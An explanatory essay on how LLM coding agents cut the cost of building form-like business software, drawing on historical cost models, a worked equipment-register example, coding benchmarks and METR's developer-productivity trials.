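# Why large language models made software cheaper to build, and which projects this makes worthwhile

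## How developer time used to decide what software got built

A large language model (LLM) is a computer model that learns patterns from large amounts of text and code and can then write both on request. A coding agent is a program that uses an LLM to read and edit files, run code and tests, and correct its work over many steps. During 2025 and 2026, these tools sharply reduced the effort of writing software, especially ordinary business programs that store, check and display records. Before that, developer time largely determined which programs got built. A firm might have dozens of ideas for useful software but only enough developers for a handful, so it dropped the rest, including many that would have worked well.

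### How software is made

To make a program, someone first specifies what it must do, for whom and with what data. Developers then write the code and test it by running it on ordinary and difficult cases and comparing the results with the specification. A colleague reviews the code, usually as a pull request, which is a proposed change that must be approved before it joins the rest of the program. The team then packages a version and releases it. For as long as the program is in use, someone maintains it by repairing faults, adapting it to new rules and new computers, and adding what users turn out to need.

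Real projects repeat these stages several times, but their order affects cost. In *Software Engineering Economics* (1984), Barry Boehm, an engineer at the defense contractor TRW, described a similar sequence, from feasibility study to the retirement of an aging program. His main economic reason for the sequence was that mistakes become much more expensive the later they are found.

Much of the software that organizations want for their own use is form-like, which means it takes in records through forms, checks and stores them, and lists or reports them. Examples include software for expense claims, stock lists and room bookings. Programmers call this pattern CRUD, for create, read, update and delete, the things a user can do to a record. Such work is usually well-specified, meaning that someone can state the correct result in advance and check it afterwards. For instance, a camera that is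 out on loan must not appear as available.

These simple programs used to take weeks. Martin Alderson, a developer with nearly 20 years of experience, describes how a small team usually built an internal tool. The team set up automatic testing and release, wrote the code that reads and writes the data, and built the core services, followed by many CRUD pages and perhaps some dashboards. It wrote the tests last and shipped the tool maybe a month after starting. Each added person also brought more meetings, tickets, handoffs and waiting for others.

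### Why labor was the main cost, and how firms estimated it

Software uses up no raw material, and a second copy costs next to nothing. The other inputs became cheaper over the decades. Alderson remembers commercial databases with license fees of five or six figures a year, before free, open-source databases such as MySQL made those fees unnecessary. Wages remained the main cost, so firms measured projects in developer-days (one day of one developer's work) or, for larger projects, person-months. Simon Willison writes in *Writing code is cheap now* (2026) that a few hundred lines of clean, tested code traditionally took a full day or more.

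The early rules of thumb that Boehm collected were crude: one working instruction per person per hour, or about 150 a month. Boehm's own model, COCOMO (the Constructive Cost Model), rested on data from 63 projects. For small teams on familiar ground, a class in which Boehm put simple inventory systems, the basic equation was

effort in person-months = 3.2 × (size in thousands of instructions)^1.05

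The exponent means that doubling the size of a program slightly more than doubles the work. For ambitious, tightly constrained systems the exponent was 1.20, so doubling the size multiplied the effort by 2.3. The estimator then adjusted the result with 15 multipliers for factors such as required reliability, complexity and the programmers' skill. In Boehm's worked example, a 10,000-instruction program for an electronic funds network came to 44 person-months before adjustment and 59 after it. By these multipliers, the best software tools of the time cut effort by only 17 percent compared with ordinary ones, while a very capable team of programmers needed about half the effort of a very weak one.

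COCOMO requires an estimate of a program's size before anyone has written it, which Boehm called the biggest difficulty in using such models. When seven teams worked from the same specification, their programs ranged from 1,514 to 4,606 instructions. Function points were one way to avoid this problem. An estimator counts the program's inputs, stored data and outputs, all of which the specification shows, and converts the weighted count into effort. The later COCOMO II includes a similar method that suits form-like applications well. In teaching slides from Queen's University, a screen counts as 1, 2 or 3 points depending on difficulty and a report as 2, 5 or 8, and a developer with ordinary experience and tools completes 13 points a month. To estimate the effort, according to slides from the University of Liverpool, the team subtracts the share of the program it can reuse from earlier work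 and divides the remaining points by the monthly rate.

These estimates were imprecise. COCOMO came within 20 percent of the actual effort about 68 percent of the time, even on the 63 projects used to calibrate it. Boehm judged that an estimate made when a program was only an idea could be wrong by a factor of four in either direction. That factor fell to two once the concept was settled, and to 1.5 once there was a written specification.

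### How much of the work was coding

Coding's share of the work depends on whether one divides up a project or a developer's week. For projects, Boehm cites a 1956 analysis of very large programs in which coding took 10 percent of the effort, specifications 40 percent and testing 50 percent.

Several surveys and some direct measurements show how developers spend their week. In *Time Warp* (2025), Kumar, Goel and colleagues asked 484 Microsoft developers in mid-2024 how many hours they had spent on each of 16 activities. Coding took about 11 percent of the week, slightly less than meetings and communication at 12 percent. Debugging took 9 percent, design 6 percent and code review 5 percent. These figures are rough because only 8 percent of invited developers gave complete answers, and the survey covered one company during a security campaign. But surveys by the research firm IDC and the software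 company Atlassian, cited in *Knowledge Activation* (2026), both found a similar share for coding, 16 percent.

In *The Work Life of Developers*, Meyer, Barton and colleagues installed monitoring software on the computers of 20 developers at four companies and logged the active window every ten seconds for an average of 11 workdays. Coding took 21.0 percent of the time, or about an hour and a half a day, and email took 14.5 percent. The true share of coding may be higher, because the researchers could not classify much of the time developers spent connected to other machines. An older observational study, reviewed in Never Work in Theory's *Software Developers' Perceptions of Productivity* (2015), put coding at 32.3 percent.

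Estimates in minutes are lower still. *Today was a Good Day*, by Meyer, Barr and colleagues, draws on 5,971 responses from Microsoft developers. Tom Zimmermann, a co-author, said on a Microsoft Research (2019) podcast that these developers wrote code for 96 minutes on a good day and 66 on a bad one. The *Global Code Time Report*, from a company that sells measurement tools, gives 52 minutes a day for more than 250,000 developers.

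The estimates differ mostly because they count different activities. The 52 minutes cover only active writing and editing, while Meyer, Barton and colleagues also counted reading code and moving around in it. One study in *Knowledge Activation* reaches more than 60 percent by including debugging and refactoring (reworking code without changing what it does). *Profiling Software Developers with Process Mining and N-Gram Language Models* (2021) summarizes a field study in which developers spent 58 percent of their time understanding existing programs. So developers spent a small part of the week typing new code and a much larger part getting code to work. Firms paid for the whole day, including meetings and email.

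### Ranking ideas by value per developer-day

When developers were scarce, it made sense to rank candidate projects by value per day of developer time and work down the list until the team's time ran out. A design blog post from the payments company Lightspark, *we built companies around the cost of building*, gives an example with twenty ideas but only enough people to build three, so seventeen were dropped, probably including a few good ones.

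Many teams turned the rule into a score. In Intercom's *RICE* (2018), Sean McBride, then a product manager at that software company, gave this one:

score = reach × impact × confidence ÷ effort

Reach is the number of customers the project will affect in a fixed period, such as a quarter. Impact is the size of the effect on each customer, on a scale from 0.25 for minimal to 3 for massive. Confidence is a percentage, normally 100, 80 or 50, that is lower when the estimates are less certain. Effort is the total time the project will take from product managers, designers and engineers, in person-months.

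McBride's three sample projects show how much the effort estimate affects the score. One reaches 450 customers a quarter with massive impact and full confidence, takes two person-months and scores 675. Another reaches 2,000 customers with medium impact at 80 percent confidence, but takes four person-months and scores 400. The third reaches 800 customers with high impact and has the lowest confidence, 50 percent, but it gets the highest score, 800, because it needs only one person-month.

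Scaled Agile's *Weighted Shortest Job First* similarly divides the cost of delay, a combined rating of user value, urgency and reduced risk, by the duration of the job. In *Double Your Development Velocity without Growing Your Team*, an article on the Linux Foundation's website, one company's software team reported that its pace doubled after it adopted RICE. The team said this was because it had previously focused on the biggest jobs, which were often not the most valuable for the time they took.

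A project could therefore go unbuilt either because it was worth less than its full cost or because other projects were worth more per developer-day. If the least valuable project a team has time for returns $3,000 per developer-day, a 20-day project must be worth $60,000 to displace it, whatever it costs to build. This is why, in Willison's account, a feature had to earn back its development cost many times over.

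### A register that nobody builds

Suppose a firm lends laptops, cameras and measuring instruments to its staff and wants a register of who has what and when it is due back. Over its lifetime, the register would save the firm $12,000 in staff time and lost equipment. A day of developer time costs $1,000.

| Work | Developer-days | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Specify | 3 | $3,000 |
| Code and test | 11 | $11,000 |
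| Review and release | 3 | $3,000 |
| Upkeep | 3 | $3,000 |
| Total | 20 | $20,000 |

The figures are illustrative, but close to what the older methods give. Four simple screens, two medium ones and two simple reports make 12 points. At 13 points a month, that takes a little over 18 working days, compared with 17 in the table before upkeep.

At $20,000 the firm does not build the register. Each developer-day would cost $1,000 and return $600, so the project would lose money even if the developers had no other work. Boehm's factor of 1.5 for a project with a written specification gives a cost between roughly $13,300 and $30,000, and even the low end exceeds the register's value. The firm would also have to spend $3,000, a quarter of what the register is worth, on the specification. In practice the idea rarely got that far, because when someone raised it in a meeting, they were told that the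 developers were busy.

### What people used instead

The equipment still had to be lent out, so people tracked the loans in a spreadsheet or on a clipboard by the cupboard. A spreadsheet costs almost nothing and can be adapted to any purpose, but it will usually let two colleagues book the same camera, and it sends no reminders unless someone sets them up. Alderson guesses that every organization has hundreds or thousands of Excel sheets that track important processes and would work better as applications. If an agency quotes $50,000 to turn one into an application, only the essential ones are worth converting. The writer and software founder Paul Ford, quoted in Slashdot's *Has the AI Disruption Arrived*, thinks that millions of dashboards, reports and project trackers ought to exist but do not, because the people who want them cannot find the budget. Both men are guessing at the number,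 and both earn their living from software, but the kind of spreadsheet Alderson describes is familiar to anyone who has worked in an office.

The other substitute was a standard product. Suppose a vendor spends $300,000 on a much fuller loan register and sells it to 1,000 firms. Each firm pays $300 towards development, plus something for sales and support. None of them would have paid $300,000, or even the $20,000 for a register of their own, but together they cover the cost. Vendors could therefore meet needs that no single customer could afford to build for.

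Software made for many customers fits each of them loosely. To find 1,000 buyers, a vendor has to build for what they have in common, so a firm that lends instruments by the half-day or needs a safety certificate with each loan must work around the product. In a 2026 Fortune opinion piece, the founder Zach Lloyd complains that such products are "built for an average use case rather than yours." Lloyd's company, Warp, sells AI tools to developers and gains if customers agree, but the complaint is much older than these tools.

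In a short passage reposted by Willison (2025), the software researcher Geoffrey Litt wrote that because code is expensive, it makes sense to develop it centrally and then distribute it at low marginal cost, the cost of serving one more customer. If code became 100 times cheaper, he argued, this would no longer make sense, and building software would often become a better choice than buying it. For the firm's register, a cut of that size could apply at most to the 11 days of coding and testing. The other nine days would still cost $9,000, which is less than the $12,000 the register is worth.

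## Why language models made form-like applications cheap to code

In the budget for the equipment register, coding and testing took 11 of the 20 developer-days. A coding agent can now do most of that work from a clear written description of what the program must do. Form-like applications benefit so much because they are fairly easy to describe clearly and because LLMs are trained on code that includes many similar programs.

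### What "well-specified" means

To test whether someone can state a task's correct result in advance and check it afterwards, two competent people can read the same description and separately write down what the program should do in a list of concrete cases. If their answers agree, and someone can compare them with what the finished program does, the task is well-specified for those cases. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) suggests related measures of ambiguity, such as counting the mutually exclusive interpretations a request allows.

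A well-specified application need not be simple, small or common, though the equipment register is all three. A payroll calculation, with its tax bands and exceptions, is neither simple nor small, but it is well-specified because the tax authority publishes the rules and an accountant can work out the right answer for any employee. Adding "flag suspicious loans" to the register would lengthen its description by only one line, but nobody could check the result until someone defined "suspicious". Company home pages are very common, yet few owners can state in advance what a good one looks like. A register of radiation detectors that must go back for calibration every 180 days is rare but well-specified.

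*Software Engineering in the Agent Era* describes five levels of specification for the same piece of work. The lowest is a one-sentence request. The next two add ordinary examples, then counterexamples and a list of things the program should not do. The fourth adds a decision table, and the fifth adds conditions that a computer can check by itself. A fuller specification takes longer to write but should save time on checking and rework, so the level that takes the least time overall probably differs from task to task.

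### Building the register from one page

A one-page specification of the register might contain a paragraph on its purpose, a list of the data to keep, and a dozen rules. Here are four of the rules, each with a way to check it.

| Rule | Check |
|---|---|
| An item can be on loan to only one person at a time. | Lend camera 12 twice. The second attempt must fail. |
| A loan lasts at most 30 days. | Enter a due date 31 days ahead. The form must refuse it. |
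| Only storekeepers can record loans and returns. | Log in as another employee and try to record one. |
| The overdue list shows every item that is past its due date. | Enter a loan that was due yesterday and open the list. |

The agent reads the page and plans a database with one table for items, one for people and one for loans. Each loan links an item to a borrower and records the dates the item was lent, due and returned. To enforce the rule in the first row, the agent can have the database reject a second loan of any item that has not been returned. It writes a script that creates the tables and runs it. The script fails with the message that the relation "people" does not exist, because it creates the loans table before the people table that loans refers to. The agent reads the message, changes the order and runs the script again.

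The agent then writes the forms for adding, lending and returning items. Each form checks its entries in the browser, so the user sees mistakes at once, and again on the server, because users can bypass the browser check. Next, the agent adds logins and permissions for storekeepers and other staff. It builds lists of available, lent and overdue items, and a report of losses by department.

The agent also turns the right-hand column of the table into automatic tests, starts the program and opens it in a browser. When it lends camera 12 a second time, the database rejects the loan, but the page goes blank because the code doesn't handle that case. The agent finds the error in the program's log and adds a message saying who has the camera. Then it logs in as an ordinary employee and sees an empty equipment list, because the permission rule that stops employees from changing records also stops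 them from reading any. The agent corrects the rule. Since a fix can break something elsewhere, it then reruns all the tests and stops when they all pass.

A person still has to supply the rules that the page left out, such as whether an item due today is already overdue this morning and what happens to a loan when the borrower leaves the firm. If nobody decides, the agent picks an answer, and the program runs either way. The person must also provide the current equipment list, access to the staff directory, an email account for reminders and somewhere to run the program. Then someone who knows the storeroom has to try the register and accept responsibility for it. Alderson found that the thinking took roughly as long as before, while implementation time fell sharply.

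Clients commonly leave rules out of their requests for paid work. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks built from real jobs on the freelancing site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000, in which the client's request left out important requirements. An agent could question a simulated client that had the full requirements, and then had to build the software without further help. The best of nine models, GPT-6 Astra, passed every acceptance test on 67 of the 100 tasks. One of the paper's examples is a rule about which cancellations earn a refund, which an agent cannot work out from programming skill alone.

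Asking questions early helps. In the original conversations between clients and freelancers, about 69 percent of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the exchange. *AM-Bench* (2026), which tested agents on incomplete and ambiguous tasks, estimated that clarification would raise their success by about eight percentage points where the background information was deficient. Missing information did more damage than ambiguous information in the fields it compared. But *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of agents that ask about software tasks before starting, found that results often leveled off or got worse as the number of questions grew.

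### From autocomplete to agents

The first widely used LLM coding tools, from about 2021, were autocomplete tools that suggested the rest of a line or function as the developer typed. From late 2022, chat assistants could write a whole form or table definition on request and explain it. With both kinds of tool, the developer still had to put the code in the right file, run it and work out what had gone wrong. With a chat assistant, that meant copying the error message about the missing "people" table into the chat, copying the new script back and trying again.

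Agents took over this carrying back and forth. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) makes the same distinction between chat assistants, which give advice, and agents, which do the work themselves. Anthropic released its agent Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI's Codex and an agent for GitHub Copilot followed that May, according to *The massive change in how software is produced*, an explainer from Gradient Institute, an Australian research organization. Hodgson (2025) notes in a blog post that practically all of these products use the same basic loop, and most use the same few models.

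The loop mattered because even a small application takes many steps. Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench* (2026), a test in which models build web applications, logged 14 models building a small social network, which took each of them between 56 and 264 actions. If each of 100 steps had an independent 5 percent chance of a mistake and nobody corrected any, the chance of a program without mistakes would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent. An agent that notices and fixes most of its mistakes can finish the job even with a model that is far from perfect. A person can make the same fixes through a chat window, but has to be there for every one.

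Scores on SWE-bench, a test built from real bugs in open-source programs, rose quickly. *Agents Write Code Faster, Cheaper*, a review from the education company DeepLearning.AI, credits Devin, an early agent from 2024, with raising the best result from 1.96 to 13.86 percent. Gradient Institute reports that on a version with 500 human-checked problems, the best models went from about a third in mid-2024 to roughly 95 percent two years later. The models also improved a great deal in that time, so these figures do not show how much of the gain came from the loop.

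### Vibe Code Bench

SWE-bench tests repairs to existing programs. Vibe Code Bench (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026), from the testing company Vals AI, is closer to the equipment register because the agent has to build a complete web application from a plain-language description of less than a page. Its 100 applications include personal tools, products for a new business and internal company tools, such as one for tracking and approving purchase requests. Published scores come from 50 of them. The agent gets up to 5 hours or 1,000 turns per build. A second AI agent then opens the application in a browser and runs 6 to 23 tests, such as creating an account, publishing a post, editing it and deleting it.

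A test passes when at least 90 percent of its steps succeed, so a test with eight steps allows no failures and a test with 11 steps allows one. An application's score is the share of its tests that pass, and a model's score is the average of its scores on all the applications.

Scores rose fast. Gemini 3 Pro, a model from November 2025, scores 14.3 percent. When Tran and colleagues published their paper in March 2026, the best of 16 models scored 61.8 percent. In October 2026, nine recent models that Malo and colleagues selected from the leaderboard scored between 86 and 92 percent. By November 11, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 93.8 percent.

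An application that fails one test out of 20 still scores 95 percent, so a score of 94 percent does not mean that 94 percent of the model's applications worked completely. Vals AI notes that no model consistently delivers applications that pass every test. The scoring is also somewhat noisy. In a check on 18 applications, the AI tester agreed with human reviewers on about 86 percent of steps, while the reviewers agreed with one another on 89 to 94 percent. A gap of one or two points between models therefore means little, but the rise from 14 to 94 percent is far too large to be noise.

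The test environment removes much of the ordinary work. The database, login, payment and email services are already running in test mode, and the agent has the keys to them. The instructions also specify the main technologies. Reviewers edited each description until everything the tests would check was either stated or something a qualified engineer would clearly infer. The application starts empty, so nobody has to import old data, such as a spreadsheet that lists the same camera under three names. The agent also doesn't need the IT department's permission to read the staff directory. Tran and colleagues did not assess security, visual design or code quality, and the test ends when the application has run once.

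The March results suggest that such connections matter. GPT-5.3-Codex, then the leader, scored 71 percent on applications that needed no outside service and 30 percent on those that needed both email and payments. It scored 77 percent on personal tools and 49 percent on company tools, which often have several user roles. Across all 16 models, 47 percent of the failures in applications that started were missing features, and 20 percent were problems with logins or roles. In another 15 percent, the program blocked something it should have allowed, most often because of faulty permission rules like the one in the register. Wrong data was only 2 percent, perhaps partly because a tester clicking through pages notices a missing button more easily than a wrong record.

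### Why agents do well on these programs

The usual explanation is that form-like programs repeat patterns common in public code, standard frameworks settle most of their design, the specification fits in the model's context window, and many errors show up when the program runs. The evidence for these claims is uneven.

An LLM writes code by predicting what comes next, so it does best on predictable code. The code behind a form looks much the same whether the record is a camera or an invoice. *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness* (2017) argues that large collections of code are predictable because developers prefer conventional, familiar code, which is easier to read. Casalnuovo (2018), in *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora*, found Java programs more repetitive than English text, even after allowing for Java's stricter grammar.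 Lopes (2017), in *DéjàVu*, reported high rates of outright duplication in the public code on GitHub.

These studies cover code in general, not form-like programs in particular. In *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026) give more direct evidence that public examples matter. They gave four models the same hard exercises in several programming languages. In Python and Java, which have around 20 million public projects each, the models solved 59 to 89 percent on the first attempt. In Gleam and MoonBit, two new languages with almost no public code when the models were trained, they solved 0 to 1 percent. Extra training on the little code available raised the rate to about 15 percent, and a further technique raised it to more than 25 percent. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

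The same result points to a weakness, because public code contains the parts of a program that many firms share but not the parts specific to one firm. If the register has to get its staff list through a library that the firm wrote itself, the model has no examples to draw on, and the library's source code may not make up for them. *To See is Not to Master* (2026) found that further training on a private library's source code did little to improve a model's ability to use that library. Reading the documentation and trying things out helps an agent, but it still lacks the public examples that make the rest of the program cheap to write.

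Frameworks, which are ready-made structures for a kind of program, reduce the number of decisions. A web framework, for example, already has a standard way to define pages, receive a form and check who is logged in. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, gave Claude Code 2,430 open-ended requests in four new projects, including an invoice tracker, without naming any product. When it picked existing tools, it tended to pick the same ones. It chose the shadcn/ui components for the interface in 90 percent of usable answers, the PostgreSQL database in 58 percent and one library for forms in 52 percent. Within each programming language, three models agreed on the top tool in 18 of 20 categories. Some of that agreement is unsurprising, since all three models came from one company and the projects already had a main framework.

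A default can be a poor choice. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) gave models projects best suited to fast languages such as C++ and Rust, and several models still wrote most of them in Python. Python is fast enough for a register with a few hundred loans a month. Logins are more worrying, because they are one of the parts of a small application where a mistake does the most harm. Claude Code wrote the login system itself in 48 percent of Ong and Vikati's usable answers, and in every usable answer for the Python project.

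The working context is the text that a model can take into account at one time. Developers measure it in tokens, pieces of text that are on average a little shorter than a word. The register's specification is perhaps 1,000 tokens long, and the finished program, at a few thousand lines, is perhaps 40,000. Leading models can take in several hundred thousand tokens or more. The agent can therefore keep every rule and all of the code in its context while it works, whereas a bank's core system would be too large to fit.

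An agent can leave a rule out of a program even when the rule is in its context. *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on building 480 open-source projects from requests that ranged from short and vague to a full specification. Agents that received the vaguer requests could ask for the missing details, but they still did worse than with the full specification, and those that uncovered more of the hidden requirements did not automatically pass more tests. The main difficulty was remembering the answers and working them into a coherent program. Vals AI likewise saw weaker models forget key parts of their instructions. This risk is smaller for a program with a dozen rules than for one with hundreds.

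Running a program reveals mistakes that cause a crash, a blank page or a failed test. In Vibe Code Bench, models that opened their own application in a browser more often scored higher, with a correlation of 0.72 across the 16 models. The number of edits had almost no relation to the score (0.09). GPT-5.2 used the browser about 26 times per application and scored 53.5 percent, while GPT-5.2-Codex used it about 9 times and scored 37.9 percent. This is only a correlation, and better models may simply test more, but it held after Tran and colleagues allowed for how long each model worked.

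Some mistakes in generated code produce no error message. Kalumin and Deshpande (2026), in *When the Application Layer Is Disposable*, asked two models to write database updates for a university system with rules such as a maximum of five students per adviser. When the request did not mention the rules, none of the 60 updates checked them. When it listed all the rules, most updates included a check, but in 40 of the 60 a forbidden change had no effect and raised no error, so the user would probably think it had gone through. Another 15 raised an error, though many of these could still let a forbidden change through if two people made changes at the same moment. The models wrote single commands without running them. An agent that tests its work might catch some of these faults, but only if its tests covered them.

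In the register, the same thing could happen when two storekeepers lend camera 12 within the same second. If the program checks that the camera is free before recording the loan, both checks may pass. One person clicking through the pages will never see this. It is easy to prevent here, because a database such as PostgreSQL can enforce a limit of one open loan per item, whatever the program does. Kalumin and Deshpande chose rules that most databases cannot enforce so easily.

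### Code generators, fourth-generation languages and low-code tools

Business programs resemble one another, and programmers have been trying to automate the repetitive part since the 1950s. In 1959 IBM introduced RPG, the Report Program Generator. The user filled in printed forms describing the input records and the layout of the report, and the computer produced a program. Later generators did the same for web applications. With Ruby on Rails, a web framework from 2004, a developer could type one command with the names of the fields and get a database table, the entry forms and the list pages.

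Code generators produced only an application's basic structure. Rails could generate the lending form, but the developer still had to write the rules that a camera on loan cannot be lent again and that only storekeepers may lend. Once the developer had edited the generated pages, running the generator again meant overwriting the edits or merging them by hand.

Fourth-generation languages, such as FOCUS and Natural, spread from the late 1970s. Users described the report or screen they wanted in a few lines, and the system worked out the steps. Developers could work very productively in these languages on jobs the designers had foreseen, but had to use an ordinary programming language for anything else. The finished program also usually depended on one vendor's product. SQL, the database query language, is often counted in this family and became universal, but it covers only the data.

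Low-code tools such as Microsoft Power Apps replaced most of the typing with drag-and-drop screens and short formulas. Many offices have used them to build registers like this one. The tools are inadequate when a firm needs a rule or connection they do not offer. Even when they offer everything the firm needs, someone has to learn the tool and assemble every screen, which a busy storekeeper rarely does. Alderson, who has often heard the promise that low-code would make developers obsolete, thought that many of the AI application builders of early 2025 were little more than low-code tools.

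An agent takes instructions in ordinary language and writes ordinary code, so it isn't limited to a fixed set of options. When the firm wants half-day loans or a safety certificate for each instrument, the agent changes the same files that a developer would. It can also use the older tools. For example, the instructions in Vibe Code Bench suggest starting with a command that generates a project skeleton.

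The agent is less consistent than a generator, which produces the same form every time. A developer can check the generator's template once and trust the result, but someone has to check each of the agent's builds. Tran and colleagues had three models build the same six applications five times each and found that 74 to 93 percent of the variation in scores came from differences between the builds, and the rest came from the scoring.

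### A benefits program with disputed rules

Some form-like programs are not well-specified. A welfare office might want software that takes in applications for a housing benefit, checks them, stores them and lists the decisions. Its screens would look much like the register's, and an agent could build most of them just as easily.

Now suppose an application comes from two parents with a young son and a daughter who studies in another city and comes home for the holidays. They earn $3,000 a month. The income limit is $2,800 for a household of three and $3,300 for a household of four, so the family qualifies only if the daughter counts as a member of the household. The regulation defines a household only as people who "normally live together". One caseworker reads this as including students and another as excluding them.

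The two caseworkers would write down different correct results for the same family, so the task is not well-specified. An agent would choose one interpretation, write tests that match it and pass them all without noticing the problem. Running the program would not reveal the problem either, and asking the client would not help as it did in Li and colleagues' tests, where the simulated client always had an answer.

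Even calculating a benefit with 200 conditions on income, savings and rent is a well-specified task if the office can work out the right answer for any family, although writing down the conditions may take weeks. The office could settle the student question itself by issuing an instruction to all its caseworkers. That would make the task well-specified even if the instruction were unfair or a court later overturned it, because a task is well-specified whenever people know what result to check for.

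In the meantime, the agent can build the application form, the storage, the income calculation and the comparison with the limit, since someone can state the right answers for these in advance. A caseworker can decide the size of the household and enter the decision and a reason in the program. If an appeals tribunal later rules that students belong to the household where they spend most nights, the office can write down the correct result for this family, and the agent can add the rule.

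## How much coding time and money have been saved

In a blog post from December 2025, Alderson argued that coding agents had cut the cost of building ordinary business software by 90 percent. The post gives an example instead of measurements. Alderson says an agent can now do in a few hours nearly all the work on an internal tool that would take a small team a month. Claude Code wrote more than 300 tests for one fairly complex tool in a few hours, which would have taken Alderson days by hand.

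The figures in Alderson's post do not all imply a 90 percent saving. If a project that took a month now takes a week, as Alderson says, the time falls by about 75 percent. The 90 percent fits Alderson's spreadsheet example, in which a $50,000 quote drops to $5,000, but both prices are guesses. If the thinking still takes as long as before, as Alderson found, the total cost can fall by 90 percent only where thinking was less than a tenth of it. In the budget for the equipment register, specification alone takes 3 of the 20 developer-days. Cutting the 11 days of coding and testing by 90 percent would roughly halve the whole job, to about 10 days.

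Malo and colleagues describe a proper test but did not run one. The tester chooses a piece of work and sets the standard for accepting it before an agent starts, then records the model charges, the hours people spend, and the cost of checking, hosting, integration and later maintenance. Calculating the percentage saved also requires the cost of the same work without AI. People remember past projects badly, so either comparable developers would have to build the same software without AI, or tasks would have to be randomly assigned to be done with or without it. The best experiments so far measure developers' hours, mostly in existing codebases.

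### METR's first trial

In a 2023 trial by Sida Peng and others, developers with GitHub Copilot wrote a basic web server in 56 percent less time than developers without it. Field experiments in companies measured output instead of time. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) cites one by Cui and others, in which output rose by 26 percent. All of these studies covered autocomplete or chat tools, because agents did not yet exist or few people used them.

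In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, saw problems with both kinds of evidence. A basic web server is unlike most development work and probably resembles much of the code that LLMs learned from. Counts of code or pull requests can rise when developers write wordier code or split one change into several. The researchers therefore ran a trial on real tasks and measured how long they took.

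For the study, 16 experienced developers listed 246 repairs and improvements they wanted to make to open-source projects they knew well. The tasks took two hours on average. After a developer described a task and forecast how long it would take, a simulated coin flip decided whether AI was allowed. The developers reported their hours, including time spent on changes reviewers asked for, and earned $150 an hour.

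The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24 percent, but tasks took 19 percent longer when they could use it (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). After the trial, they still believed that AI had saved them 20 percent of their time. Economists had predicted a saving of 39 percent and machine learning researchers 38 percent.

The trial took place between February and June 2025, so it is weak evidence about current tools. The developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, with the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Only 44 percent had used Cursor before. The conditions also favored working by hand. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict quality standards, and the developers had worked on them for five years on average, so they already knew where a change belonged. A new equipment register, by contrast, has no old code to learn. Becker and colleagues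 warned against applying the slowdown to other settings or to later models. The finding that holds up best is the gap of 39 percentage points between the developers' estimates and the measured effect, which is a reason to distrust any unmeasured estimate, including Alderson's.

### The follow-up and the missing tasks

METR (2026) started a larger trial in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading. It covered 57 developers, 143 code repositories and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and newer.

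| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Follow-up, returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Follow-up, new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both intervals in the follow-up include zero, so neither result on its own rules out that AI made no difference.

METR thinks these figures probably understate the saving, because the trial missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most. A developer who submitted a task had a 50 percent chance of having to do it without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of the developers told METR they had held back some tasks for that reason. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

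Leaving even a few tasks out of a trial can greatly change the result. Suppose a developer has eight 2-hour tasks on which AI saves 10 percent and two 20-hour tasks that AI cuts to 2 hours each. AI reduces the total from 56 hours to 18.4, a saving of 67 percent. If the developer keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, the researchers measure a saving of only 10 percent. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how much the missing tasks changed the real result.

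Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. The lower pay of $50 an hour probably contributed. Others were less likely to finish a task when a coin flip assigned it to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Time was also harder to record because developers often did something else while the agent worked. METR concluded that AI had probably sped developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but it considers the trial very weak evidence of the size of the speedup.

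The speedup varied by task and developer even in the data that METR did collect. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 6 percent overall, 12 percent on tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25 percent for the developer who gained most. None of these figures is close to 90 percent, though no reanalysis can recover the tasks that developers never submitted.

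### Later measurements

To avoid paying people to work without AI, METR (2026) tried using records of ordinary work to estimate the time saved. A researcher collected 5,305 Claude Code sessions that seven METR staff members ran in January 2026. An LLM read a summary of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the same successful result without AI. The researcher compared this estimate with the time the staff member spent, counting every ten-minute period in which the person typed at least one message.

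By this measure, people worked between 1.5 and 13 times as fast as they would have without AI, which means the work took 33 to 92 percent less time. The top of the range reaches Alderson's figure. However, METR treats the factors as a soft upper limit. The LLM usually guessed longer times than people did in the 34 cases where METR could compare them. Staff also chose which tasks to give Claude Code, and some were extras they would otherwise have skipped. Meetings reduce the gain further. Someone who codes four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings gets through what used to be 20 hours of work in an 8-hour day, which is 2.5 times as much.

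The person with the highest factor usually had more than two agents running at once, while the others mostly ran one. METR's trials assigned tasks one at a time, so they may not have measured any savings from running agents in parallel. But a person who runs several agents at once may be giving them less valuable work.

The newest trial gave every participant the same task, which avoids the problem of missing tasks. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on November 30, participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that gives an AI model extra training. They were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the others' eight-hour results, a speedup of 1.8 times. Nobody worked without AI, so the trial measures only the gain from a better model.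 If people with Opus 4.6 were already faster than people working by hand, the total gain from AI is larger than 1.8 times. The task is also rather different from building a register, because a script's speed is easy to measure and improve step by step.

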